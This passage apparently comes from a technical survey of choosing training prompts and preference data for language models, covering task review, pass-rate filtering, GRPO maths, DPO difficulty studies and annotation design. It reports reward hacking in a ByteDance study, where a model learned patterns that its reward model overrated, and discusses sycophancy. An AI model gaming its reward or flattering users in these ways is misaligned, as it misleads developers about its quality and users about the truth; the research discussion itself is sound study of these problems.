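Later projects don't settle the matter. PLLuM's 70-billion-parameter chat model, fine-tuned on about 77,600 instructions and then on preference data, scored 64.4 on Polish national exams. Meta's Llama 3.3 model of the same size scored 67.1 after fine-tuning on what Pęzik and colleagues describe as millions of manually written instructions. The gap is small for such a large difference in data, but PLLuM's model also had extra pre-training on Polish text, and exams largely test what a model learned in pre-training. Developers who can afford large sets use them, as Olmo 3's did. LIMA's result shows how little data a model needs to become a decent assistant, which is a lower standard than being good at mathematics, coding and following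 detailed constraints.

Crawford reports a more direct test of task quality in RL. Snorkel accepted tasks that a model could achieve, that took real work, and that had correct logic and a reliable software environment. The company then trained the same model separately on accepted tasks and on an equal number of rejected ones, with the same computing budget. Accepted tasks improved the model by about 6%, and rejected tasks by about 1%. In the talk, Crawford doesn't identify the model, the test or the measure, or say whether the figures are percentage points. Snorkel markets its training data as high quality, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

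Some of the extra gain may also have come from harder tasks instead of better checking. The rejected tasks could include trivial ones as well as broken ones, and the accepted tasks took twice as many tool calls (actions such as running a command) on average.

A developer has to choose between reviewed tasks and a larger number of unreviewed ones, but even a perfect version of this test would compare good tasks with bad ones. Suppose a task costs $100 to write and $25 to review, and 60% of drafts are good. With $10,000, a developer can buy and review 80 drafts and keep 48 good tasks. Without review, the developer can buy 100 drafts, of which 60 are good and 40 bad. Reviewing therefore leaves fewer good tasks, and is worthwhile only if the bad ones do enough harm or waste enough computing time, or if feedback helps the writers improve.

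In RL, a task that no model can complete only wastes computing time. A task whose test rewards wrong answers is worse, since it trains the model to give them. An audience member asked Crawford what would happen if Snorkel trained on accepted and rejected tasks together, but he had no result for that experiment, which would have shown how much harm the rejected tasks do.

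## Choosing which prompts to train on

After review, a developer may still have more sound prompts than it can use. The choice matters most in RL, where the model writes several answers each time a prompt is used, and a prompt it learns nothing from takes as much computing time as any other. Developers mostly select by difficulty (how well the model already does on a prompt) and diversity (how much the chosen prompts differ).

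### Prompts the model always or never solves

Olmo 3's method of comparing each answer's score with its group's average is a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method. *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the usual formula for the advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of answer $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \varepsilon}.$$

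Here $r_i$ is the answer's score, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Olmo 3's version leaves out the division. When a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, a group in which all the answers pass or all fail has every score equal to the average, so every advantage is zero. *MaPP* (2026) credits this observation to DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO.

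How often this happens depends on the pass rate $p$. If the model makes $k$ independent attempts, they all pass with probability $p^k$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Every other group is mixed, so the chance that the prompt gives a training signal is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

With eight attempts and a pass rate of 0.5, all eight pass with probability of about 0.004 and all eight fail with the same probability, so the group is informative with probability 0.992. With a pass rate of 0.05, all eight fail with probability 0.663, so the probability of an informative group falls to 0.337. A pass rate of 0.95 gives the same figure because the formula is symmetric in passes and fails. Using 32 attempts would raise the probability from 0.337 to 0.81 but require four times as much sampling.

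The formula gives how often a group is mixed, not how much the model learns from it. When four answers in eight pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of about 0.9. When only one passes, it gets about 2.5, and *ThinkPrior* shows that the squared advantages add up to the same total in both groups. Without division by the group's standard deviation, as in Olmo 3, the total is 2 for the group with four passing answers and 0.875 for the group with one. The case for prompts of medium difficulty is therefore stronger in Olmo 3's version.

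### Filtering by pass rate

The simplest filter has the model try each prompt a few times before training and drops the prompts it always solves or always fails. But a few attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. A filter that drops prompts with no successes in eight attempts loses about 66% of prompts with a true pass rate of 5%, although the model can sometimes solve them. A filter can also wrongly drop prompts as too easy. Olmo 3 dropped prompts that its smaller model solved more than five times in eight, and a prompt with a true pass rate of 50% has a 14% chance of doing that well by luck.

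Pass rates also go out of date as the model improves. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) describes a filter that first selects maths prompts using past results and then rechecks them. Most prompts that passed the first stage but failed the second were relatively easy, presumably because the model had since learned to solve them.

A developer can avoid stale estimates by generating the answers during training and discarding the uniform groups, but *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out that this uses compute on answers that are then thrown away. Other methods predict the pass rate and update the prediction after each group. If every pass rate seems equally likely at first and the model then passes two attempts in eight, the estimate becomes (2 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 30%. *LEEPS* (2026) also chooses some prompts because their usefulness is still uncertain, so a prompt with an unlucky start can be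 chosen again.

Filtering doesn't always help, even when it produces more mixed groups. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter that keeps the prompts with predicted pass rates nearest to one half. Across twelve settings, the filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points. It significantly improved the model in four of the five settings where the average predicted pass rate was below one half, and in none of the seven where the average was above. The filter made the training prompts easier in those five settings and harder in the other seven.

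Another result from the same experiments suggests that the easier prompts mattered more than the mixed groups. For the very small Qwen3-0.6B, a filter aimed at a pass rate of 0.85 helped as much as one aimed at 0.5, although it produced about as many mixed groups as no filter. But avoiding prompts the model can't solve can't be the whole explanation either, because the 0.85 filter cut the share of groups with no successes from 25% to 10% for the larger Qwen3-1.7B without improving that model.

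Two prompts with the same pass rate may also differ in how much the model learns from them. *Where Groups Split* (2026) sorted maths prompts into thirds by Qwen3-1.7B's initial pass rate, then used a small predictor, called a probe, to divide each third into halves by how likely the prompts seemed to give mixed groups. In the hardest third, training on the half rated more likely to do so led to 40.1% accuracy, compared with 32.8% for the other half, although both halves started with the same average pass rate. A filter based only on pass rates would treat the two halves alike and might discard both.

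Selection also changes what training optimises, because the RL objective is an average over prompts. *Prompts Live on an Arc* shows that favouring prompts with certain pass rates changes this objective even if the scoring stays the same. For example, if a developer removes each prompt once the model solves it reliably, nothing in training directly rewards the model for continuing to solve it. Occasionally returning a few solved prompts to the pool would show whether the model can still solve them.

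### ByteDance's low-scoring prompts

Many prompts have no pass-or-fail test, so a reward model has to score the answers. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance studied what happens when a developer simply adds more prompts to this kind of training. They used two models, with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. They started with a million prompts from public sources and annotators, then collected about five million more, mainly from open sources. The five million figure comes from the main text, but a chart caption and the appendix give six million new prompts, perhaps because someone used the combined total.

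Adding the new prompts to the original million brought no gain, and the smaller model's overall score stayed at 37.7. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

To find out why, Shen and colleagues looked at the scores from their reward model, which compared each answer with a reference answer and rated it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known solution. For other tasks, another reward model picked the best of several answers from the SFT model. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, so the model seemed to be beating references that were supposed to be about as good as possible.

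The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references. The model had learned to include patterns that the reward model overrated, a problem known as reward hacking. The hacking was more common and more severe in answers with higher scores.

They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and added them to the original million. Since typical scores differ between subjects, they first adjusted the scores within each subject. They called this method Pre-PPO, after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the RL algorithm they used. To save computing time, they used the smaller model to choose the prompts and reused the selection for the larger one.

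They also changed the order of training. The model began with coding prompts, whose answers a program can test, then gradually received mathematics and finally the full mix. The two changes together gave these overall scores:

| Model | Test set | Original prompts | Selected prompts and new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion parameters | First version | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| 25 billion parameters | Harder version | 23.9 | 25.1 |
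| 150 billion parameters | First version | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| 150 billion parameters | Harder version | 34.0 | 35.4 |

The gains are small but consistent. The largest were in science and mathematics (3.9 points for the larger model on the harder test) and coding (3.2 points for the same model on the first test), while some language tasks got slightly worse. Human raters also preferred the new version of the larger model, scoring it 67.6 overall against 64.4 (p = .01). Of the five skills they rated, only science and mathematics improved significantly, and they noticed more problems with how the new model displayed code.

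Most of the larger model's gain came from prompt selection. On the harder test, selecting prompts with Pre-PPO alone raised its score from 34.0 to 35.1, and training on code and mathematics first added another 0.3. With the smaller model, Pre-PPO made little difference for the first 2,000 steps, but scores then kept rising while the original version's levelled off. Starting with code and mathematics helped sooner, and the smaller model's coding score passed the original version's plateau within 1,000 steps.

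Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. This fits the reward-hacking explanation, because only about a tenth of the new prompts scored at or below 0.5, and a larger selection would have included many with inflated scores. But no run used a random 10% of the new prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing low-scoring prompts and how much from adding fewer prompts.

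The method also discarded useful prompts. When the researchers put back the mathematics and logic prompts it had removed, overall performance improved slightly. A high score on these prompts may only mean that the model answered correctly. A prompt with a wrong reference answer will score badly however well the model does, so Pre-PPO, which favors low-scoring prompts, can concentrate errors, just as asking human writers for prompts that a model fails can.

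With better scoring, more of the five million prompts might have been usable. Test results kept improving throughout training on tasks scored by programs. They improved for about 2,800 steps on tasks where the reward model had a known solution to compare with, and for about 2,100 steps where it had only an answer from the SFT model. Low-scoring prompts were a good choice partly because the high scores were unreliable, so a developer with a more reliable reward model would have less reason to prefer low-scoring prompts.

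### Hard examples in DPO

Two studies of DPO reached the opposite conclusion, that difficult examples made training worse. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the difficulty of a preference pair with the DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score that DPO gives the preferred answer minus the score it gives the other one. The loss is 0.13 when $\Delta$ is 2 and rises to 2.13 when $\Delta$ is −2, which means the other answer scored higher. The researchers split the data in half, trained a model on one half and measured its loss on the other, so no model rated pairs it had already seen. They did this three times in both directions, averaged the results, and counted pairs with a high loss as difficult.

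They then trained four models of seven to nine billion parameters on two datasets, and every model did better without the difficult pairs. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. The gains on MT-Bench, a different test, were small. Mistral's score rose from 7.3 to 7.4 and Llama's from 7.7 to 8.0. They also ordered the selected pairs from easy to difficult, but random order worked about as well.

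Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause of the harm from difficult pairs, since a model that has learned the general pattern will predict the opposite label. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs and saw no improvement. This test is crude, because if 30% of those pairs had wrong labels, reversing all of them would correct the 30% and spoil the other 70%. A better test reversed only the labels that another reward model flagged as wrong, and it raised win rates by less than a percentage point. This suggests that most of the harm came from something else, unless the other reward model missed many of the errors.

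Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceeded the models' capacity. In support, they found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with three billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, studied the difficulty of prompts rather than pairs. They had the model write five answers to each prompt, then used DPO to train it on the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. They called a prompt difficult if ten answers from the model had a low average reward.

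Training on the hardest quarter of the prompts produced a weaker model than training on the same number of easier ones. For one eight-billion-parameter model, the length-corrected win rate was 24.2% with the hardest prompts and 29.5% with the easier ones. Training on only the easiest 30% gave 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for the full set and 33.5% for a random 30%. The researchers chose 30% because it did best on AlpacaEval 2, which inflates the result on that test, but the easy prompts also did better on a second test.

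Using a much larger model's answers as the preferred answers to the hardest prompts didn't help, so poor answers alone probably don't explain the problem. The gap almost disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model of the same size (34.3% for hard prompts and 34.8% for easier ones).

Average reward is an awkward measure of difficulty, because a reward model's scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable. The model might score every answer to a plain factual question lower than every answer to a request for advice, and the filter would then remove easy factual questions. Xiao and colleagues checked their measure by asking GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of 200 prompts from each quarter, and its ratings agreed with the measure in more than 85% of cases. Average reward therefore seems to track difficulty, at least as a language model judges it.

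Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping the difficult pairs. They rank pairs by $\Delta$, as Gao and colleagues in effect do, since the loss rises whenever $\Delta$ falls. But they keep the 10% with the smallest $\Delta$, the end that Gao and colleagues discard. They argue that pairs the model already separates easily contribute little, because the loss pushes the model in proportion to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is 0.5 when $\Delta$ is 0 and 0.12 when it is 2.

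The weight keeps growing as $\Delta$ falls below zero, so the same argument favours mislabelled pairs. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable, but their ranking puts the most negative ones first.

The studies measure difficulty with different kinds of models. Gao and colleagues used models of the same kind as the one they were training, taken right after SFT, while Qi and colleagues used a separate model that had already been through preference training. A pair that this separate model rates as close may involve a fine distinction that the model in training can still learn.

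The benefit Qi and colleagues found is also fairly small. On four datasets, training on the 10% of pairs they selected gave length-corrected win rates between 17.9% and 20.6%, about 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points higher than training on a random 10%. No single comparison is convincing, because a plain win rate near 18% on the test's 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, but the selected pairs beat the random ones on all four datasets. On UltraFeedback, the selected pairs did no better than the full set (18.41% and 18.44%).

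Qi and colleagues also report beating Gao and colleagues' method, but they limited that method to 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues recommend using half for UltraFeedback.

### What "difficult" means

"Difficult" means something different in each study, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) use another definition in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*. They kept a prompt if a reward model scored GPT-4's answer above their own model's by more than a set margin. This rule discards prompts that both models answer badly, because the two scores are too close. Hu and colleagues didn't test the effect of this step separately.

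| Study | A prompt or pair is difficult if... | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* | few attempts are likely to pass | Medium difficulty, which helped only when the pool was hard |
| Shen and colleagues | the answer scores low against a reference | Most difficult 10% of new prompts |
| Gao and colleagues | similar models disagree with the preference label | Easiest 50% or 60% of pairs |
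| Xiao and colleagues | the model's answers have a low average reward | Easiest 30% of prompts |
| Qi and colleagues | an already trained model barely agrees, or disagrees, with the label | Most difficult 10% of pairs |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4's answer scores much higher | Difficult prompts, without a separate test |

A low score can come from a prompt just beyond the model's ability, a prompt far beyond it, or a mistake in the reference or label. Only the first kind of prompt is clearly worth keeping, and none of these measures can identify it reliably. A high score may come from a good answer or from one that exploits a flaw in the reward model.

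The best selection therefore depends on what the pool contains and how reliable the scores are. For ByteDance, the main danger was falsely high scores, and low-scoring prompts were safer. In the two DPO studies that favoured easy examples, the hard ones seemed too difficult for small models, and the problem shrank as the models got stronger. None of the DPO models had more than 14 billion parameters, so discarding half the data for a much larger model without a new test would be a mistake.

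Difficulty also varies between models. When Xiao and colleagues compared the hardest quarter of prompts for each of two models, about three-fifths of the prompts were the same. A developer who borrows another model's difficulty ratings will therefore misjudge many prompts. Borrowed ratings can still be useful, as ByteDance's reuse of the smaller model's selection shows. Any selection should also have to beat a random one of the same size, since a random tenth of UltraFeedback gave Qi and colleagues a win rate of 17.5%, less than a percentage point below the rate for the full set.

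### Filtering by the spread of scores

A developer can also measure directly whether a model's answers to a prompt differ in score. ByteDance did this for Seed1.5-VL, a model that works with both images and text. For prompts without a definite answer, it generated several answers with its best internal models and scored them with its latest reward model. It dropped the prompt if the highest score was too close to the average:

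$$\max_i r_i - \bar{r} < \text{threshold}.$$

This filter removes prompts for which the reward model scores better and worse answers about the same. It also treats some groups of answers differently even though their scores are equally spread out. If four answers score 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the highest is 0.45 above the average, but if they score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, it is only 0.15 above. The filter is therefore more likely to keep prompts where a good answer is rare than those where a bad one is rare. That makes sense for teaching new skills, but it could remove a medical question that the model usually answers well and occasionally answers dangerously.

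A small spread in scores can also come from errors in the reward model. For example, two notes to a neighbour may get the same score even though one doesn't mention Tuesday, a difference a person would notice at once. A large spread may come from reward hacking or random error in the scores. Having people read samples of both the kept and rejected prompts would be a sensible check.

Seed1.5-VL filtered science and mathematics problems with definite answers by pass rate, making 16 attempts at each problem and removing those with no correct answers or with more than 75% correct. Even with 16 attempts, this filter would remove 44% of the problems that the model solves one time in twenty.

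*Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), which describes a model that reads Japanese documents, combines the two approaches. Its filter requires a spread of scores and an average that is neither very high nor very low, because a very low average may mean that the prompt is unlearnable or the reference is faulty. Its scores give partial credit, as rubrics also can, so a hard document can be useful even if the model never reads all of it correctly.

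### Measuring diversity

A set of prompts can have ideal pass rates and still consist entirely of algebra. To measure diversity, developers often use embeddings, lists of numbers like those with which Sencar and colleagues compared their prompts. If $v_a$ is the list for prompt $a$ and there are $N$ prompts, the average distance between pairs is

$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{a<b} \lVert v_a - v_b \rVert.$$

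A high average distance between prompts doesn't guarantee good coverage. Suppose a set has 500 near-copies of a request for a business plan and 500 near-copies of a geometry question, and the two groups are 1 unit apart. The average distance is about 0.5, which could be higher than the average for 1,000 different everyday requests that lie closer together.

Clustering avoids this problem by grouping neighbouring prompts and then counting the groups or sampling from them, as Yasunaga and colleagues did with their synthetic prompts. The result depends on how finely the method divides the prompts, and a cluster of meaningless requests counts as much as a cluster of medical questions.

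A third approach is to label what each prompt asks for. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag the prompts in existing SFT datasets with their topics and intentions. They defined a dataset's diversity as the share of all known tags it contains and its complexity as the average number of tags per prompt. They then chose 6,000 prompts that had many tags and together covered a wide range of them. Models with 13 billion parameters scored 6.44 and 6.55 on MT-Bench after training on this selection, ahead of several models trained on much more data.

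Counting tags measures how many things a prompt involves, which is only loosely related to difficulty. The bicycle repairer's business plan might get tags for planning, finance and writing, while a very hard proof gets only "mathematics". Rare subjects can also lose their tags. ChatGPT produced more than 100,000 different tags, and Lu and colleagues dropped those that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541 before they merged similar ones. Many of the dropped tags were probably noise, but a rare subject without a tag could no longer count towards diversity.

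Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, compared several ways of choosing 6,000 examples from two pools, one of 300,000 fairly good examples and one of 100,000 weaker ones. Their method, Deita, scores complexity, quality and diversity. To build the complexity scorer, they had ChatGPT rewrite each of 2,000 prompts five times, making it harder each time, and then rank the six versions side by side. They trained a smaller model to predict these rankings and used it to score the whole pool. They trained a quality scorer on answers in much the same way. For diversity, Deita considers examples one at a time and adds each only if its embedding is far enough from those already chosen.

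Compared with random selection, choosing the most complex prompts raised the MT-Bench score from 5.84 to 6.27 in the good pool and from 4.93 to 5.57 in the weak pool. Choosing the longest prompts raised it only to 5.89 in the good pool and lowered it to 4.00 in the weak pool, so length is a poor substitute for complexity.

In a separate test of diversity, random selection from the weak pool scored 4.34, InsTag's method 4.46, and the embedding filter 4.68. In the other pool, they scored 5.82, 6.10, and 6.17. Random selection from the weak pool scored 4.93 in the previous test. That 0.59-point difference between tests is larger than either diversity method's gain over random selection in that pool, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

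Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, made a broader comparison. From 117,000 prompts with newly written answers, they built sets of equal size that ranged from the least to the most diverse, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each. They varied diversity by topic cluster, by tag and by token, and did so separately for prompts and answers. These are the estimated changes in score between the least and most diverse sets, on a scale where 50 means equal to a model trained on 10,000 random examples:

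| Diversity measured by | Prompts, 10,000 examples | Prompts, 30,000 examples | Answers, 10,000 examples | Answers, 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic clusters | +2.37 | +1.45 | +0.73 | +0.59 |
| Tags | +4.93 | +2.07 | +3.61 | +2.00 |
| Tokens | −5.45 | −1.80 | +5.35 | +10.06 |

Selecting prompts by tag worked better than selecting them by topic cluster, and selecting for a greater variety of tokens made the model worse. A prompt can use unusual words to ask for a common task. Diverse prompts helped less in the larger sets, perhaps because 30,000 prompts cover most common tasks however one chooses them.

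In SFT, the diversity of the answers mattered more than the diversity of the prompts, which makes sense because the model learns to produce the answers. The same language model wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it may have favoured models that wrote like it did, although other judges mostly agreed with it. The result gives little guidance for RL, where the developer chooses only the prompts.

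Diversity filters also make mistakes, especially with prompts that differ in one important detail. Two versions of the bicycle repairer's request, one with an October opening and one with a March opening, would have almost identical embeddings and the same tags, so a filter would probably drop one as a near-duplicate. But the cash runs short in only one version, and a model trained on both has a better chance of learning to check the months instead of repeating a standard warning.

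Choosing prompts by difficulty can also make them less diverse. If a model solves nearly all of its cooking prompts and half of its algebra prompts, a single pass-rate limit will remove most of the cooking prompts and leave the algebra. Adjusting scores within each subject, as Shen and colleagues did, reduces this problem. For Seed1.5-VL, ByteDance balanced the prompts across abilities before filtering them by spread, so the filter could still make them unbalanced. A developer who filters within each subject and sets a minimum number of prompts for each can keep some cooking prompts, even if the model learns less from them.

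## Prompts for comparing answers

A prompt is useful for preference data only if its answers differ in a way that matters to the user and that the annotator can judge. A prompt can pass every filter for difficulty and diversity without meeting this condition. When that happens, the annotator must still pick an answer, and the reward model will be trained on her guess as if it were a preference.

### How much one comparison tells

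In the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks answer A over answer B with probability $P = \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores. Let $c$ be 1 if she picks A and 0 if she picks B. The log-probability of her choice is

$$\ell = c\log P + (1-c)\log(1-P),$$

and its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $c - P$. A choice that was nearly certain in advance therefore barely changes the estimate of $\Delta$. Averaging the squared slope over both possible choices gives the information in one comparison:

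$$I = P(1-P)^2 + (1-P)P^2 = P(1-P).$$

After $n$ comparisons of the same pair, the estimate of $\Delta$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. The information $I$ is highest, at 0.25, when $P$ is 0.5, and falls to 0.0475 when $P$ is 0.95. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes 16 comparisons in the first case and 84 in the second.

This seems to favour prompts that split annotators evenly, but the formula assumes that they respond to a real difference. Suppose a share $g$ of them can't tell the answers apart and guess. The share who pick A becomes $Q = g/2 + (1-g)P$, and the information about $\Delta$ becomes

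$$I_g = \frac{(1-g)^2\,[P(1-P)]^2}{Q(1-Q)}.$$

When $P$ is 0.5, this is $0.25(1-g)^2$. If 80% of annotators guess, each comparison carries 4% as much information as it would if nobody guessed, and the same precision takes 400 comparisons instead of 16. If everyone guesses, no number of comparisons is enough. The split is even in all these cases, so you can't tell from it how many people guessed.

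The formula also leaves out what the reward model has already learned. A reward model learns little from a pair on which 95% of people agree if it already ranks the answers as they do, but a lot if it ranks them the other way round. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case at Anthropic, where reward models scored a fluent account of US presidential elections that contained subtle errors much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance. Prompts like this are valuable if annotators check the facts, but Anthropic didn't expect its annotators to do much checking, and the annotators often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

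### Three prompts with the same split

Suppose ten annotators compare two answers to each of three prompts, and every prompt splits them five to five. A week later they judge the same pairs again. These figures are invented:

| Prompt | The two answers | Same choice a week later |
|---|---|---|
| How many teeth does an adult dog have? | Both say 42, in different words | 5 of 10 |
| Write a four-line poem for my dog's tenth birthday. | One is funny, one is wistful | 7 of 10 |
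| Is it wrong to keep a big dog in a small flat? | One says yes, one says long walks make up for it | 9 of 10 |

For the question about teeth, the annotators are guessing. A better factual prompt would be one that some models get wrong, such as whether dogs can eat grapes. Telling an owner that a few grapes are safe is dangerous, and an annotator can look up the correct answer in a minute.

The poems differ, but the prompt gives no reason to prefer either, so annotators choose by taste or mood. If the prompt added that children will read the poem aloud at a party, annotators would have a criterion to judge by, and most would probably pick the funny one.

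People hold stable but opposing views on the question about the flat. If each group picks its preferred answer 90% of the time, the score gap is 2.2 for one group and −2.2 for the other. A reward model trained on the pooled choices learns a gap of zero, as it does for the teeth. The comparisons are useful only if the data records who made each choice.

Automatic filters can confuse these cases. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5, then dropped pairs with equal grades, from which they thought a reward model could learn nothing, and pairs with extremely different grades, which they thought it could already tell apart. But equal grades can mean two identical answers or two good answers from opposite points of view. The filter would rightly drop the question about teeth, but it would probably also drop the one about the flat. It removed nearly 60% of the pairs, and human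 annotators then discarded about half of the rest. The human check seems to have been worthwhile, since a reward model with 65 billion parameters averaged 71.4% accuracy when trained on the roughly 30,000 pairs that passed it, compared with 70.4% when trained on the roughly 54,000 pairs available before it.

Repeating some judgements is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". With only 29 comparisons in the second group, 58.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The researchers used only the "much better" judgements to test their models, and Anthropic had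 also left out comparisons with the weakest stated preference. Both rules remove guesses, but they also remove small differences that people do notice.

### Should the person who writes the prompt judge the answers?

Lambert raises this question and credits it to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The concern is sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. Someone who writes "Keeping a big dog in a flat is cruel, isn't it?" may prefer whichever answer says yes. Training on many such choices would reward agreement. Another annotator is less likely to share the writer's opinion or to feel flattered by an answer that praises it.

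The person who wrote a prompt knows what she wanted. If she asked for a birthday poem for her dog and the dog is dying, she will see that a funny poem is wrong, which a stranger wouldn't know. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) studies whether people prefer chatbots that write as they do. It describes as unclear whether ratings by the user or by third parties better reflect users' preferences, and it collects both.

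Anthropic had the same people write and judge. In 2022, its crowdworkers chatted with a model about tasks of their own choosing, such as editing a document or discussing a plan. The model gave two answers at each turn, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate "red-teaming" task, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two. Anthropic collected the comparisons in three batches as its models improved:

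| Models that wrote the answers | Helpfulness | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Early models | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same, with a reward model picking the best of several answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RL, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the main source of data, and about 20 prolific workers produced roughly 80% of the data from it. Anthropic chose which workers to keep by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the still unproven theory that people who write good prompts are also good judges. Workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that members of a separate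 group that had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. The gap between the two companies' results can't be attributed to who wrote the prompts, because OpenAI had screened its annotators with a test, the prompts and answers were different, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was unusually hard.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which the people who wrote the prompts do not compare the answers. Its 40,476 samples use prompts from two logs of real use. General and science prompts come from WildChat, balanced by topic and complexity. Coding and multilingual prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had volunteered by April 2023. For each prompt, two different models out of 17 wrote the answers, and three to five annotators compared them on a six-point scale with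 no option for a tie. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators needed work experience as software engineers, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language.

These requirements help with prompts that a layperson couldn't judge, but what annotators look for also depends on their instructions. Annotators comparing code were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the coding comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests only correctness and where guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the attention to style explains the low score. A prompt that asks for a quick script to run once would have given annotators a reason to ignore missing comments.

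These datasets can't answer Schulman's question, because they differ in their prompts, models and annotators as well as in who judged the answers. A fair test would give the same pairs of answers to the prompt writers and to strangers, with one answer in each pair agreeing with an opinion in the prompt. If the writers chose that answer much more often than the strangers did, that would be a good reason to have different people write the prompts and judge the answers, at least for prompts that state an opinion. For other prompts, such as the birthday poem, a note from the writer about what she wanted might give a stranger most of the information he needs to judge the answers. The experts who wrote the NADA questions judged the answers themselves, but they could have swapped questions with another team.

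### Single requests and conversations

Having one person write the prompts and another pick the answers is much harder in a conversation. As Lambert points out, somebody has to pick an answer before the conversation can go on, and the writer can't wait for someone else to do it. The conversation usually continues with the answer the writer picked. Each turn then becomes a separate training item, with everything before it as part of the prompt.

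Comparing answers at each turn of a conversation yields several comparisons from one opening request, but they aren't independent. Anthropic's conversations typically had about four comparisons each, so the first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons probably came from around 11,000 conversations. Later turns also follow only the answers the annotator chose. If she always picks the answer that fits what she meant, the data has few conversations in which the model has to recover from a misunderstanding.

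In Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, workers picked the more harmful answer and the conversation continued from it, so the exchanges got steadily worse, while the helpfulness conversations got better. This was useful for studying bad behaviour, but Bai and colleagues believe it made training a model to be both helpful and harmless harder. They recommend continuing from the better answer. A developer who wants the model to practise recovering from a bad answer could continue from the worse one in a small share of ordinary conversations, then ask annotators to pick the better reply from then on.

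Answers can also become more alike as a conversation proceeds. In PRISM, a 2024 dataset, up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the model the participant rated highest then supplied both answers at every later turn. Those later answers were more alike in style and content, and their ratings were closer. Later turns therefore need answers that differ more, which a second model could provide.

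HelpSteer3 takes its conversations from existing logs instead of collecting them live. Its samples include an average of 3.5 turns of context, and annotators judge only the final answer. NVIDIA didn't want ChatGPT's text in the data, so it had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier replies. The user's messages stayed the same, although they were reactions to the original replies. If a user wrote "I like the second idea", the new second idea may be one that the user never saw. A reviewer could catch the worst of these mismatches by checking whether each user message makes sense after the new reply. For prompts that don't depend on earlier replies, a single turn is cheaper and less prone to error.

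### Adding a constraint that one answer breaks

A developer can deliberately make two answers differ in a known way. Lambert gives the example of a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". The developer asks a model for the poem once with this constraint and once without it. The training prompt includes the constraint, the poem written with it becomes the preferred answer, and the other poem becomes the rejected one. The reason for the preference is clear, and a program can check the label by testing whether every sentence in each poem starts with "g".

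The check is necessary because an answer can meet a constraint by luck. If a prompt asks for a note to a neighbour in under 60 words, many notes that a model writes without that limit will be short enough anyway, and those pairs would be mislabelled. Fewer of these notes would meet a 25-word limit by luck.

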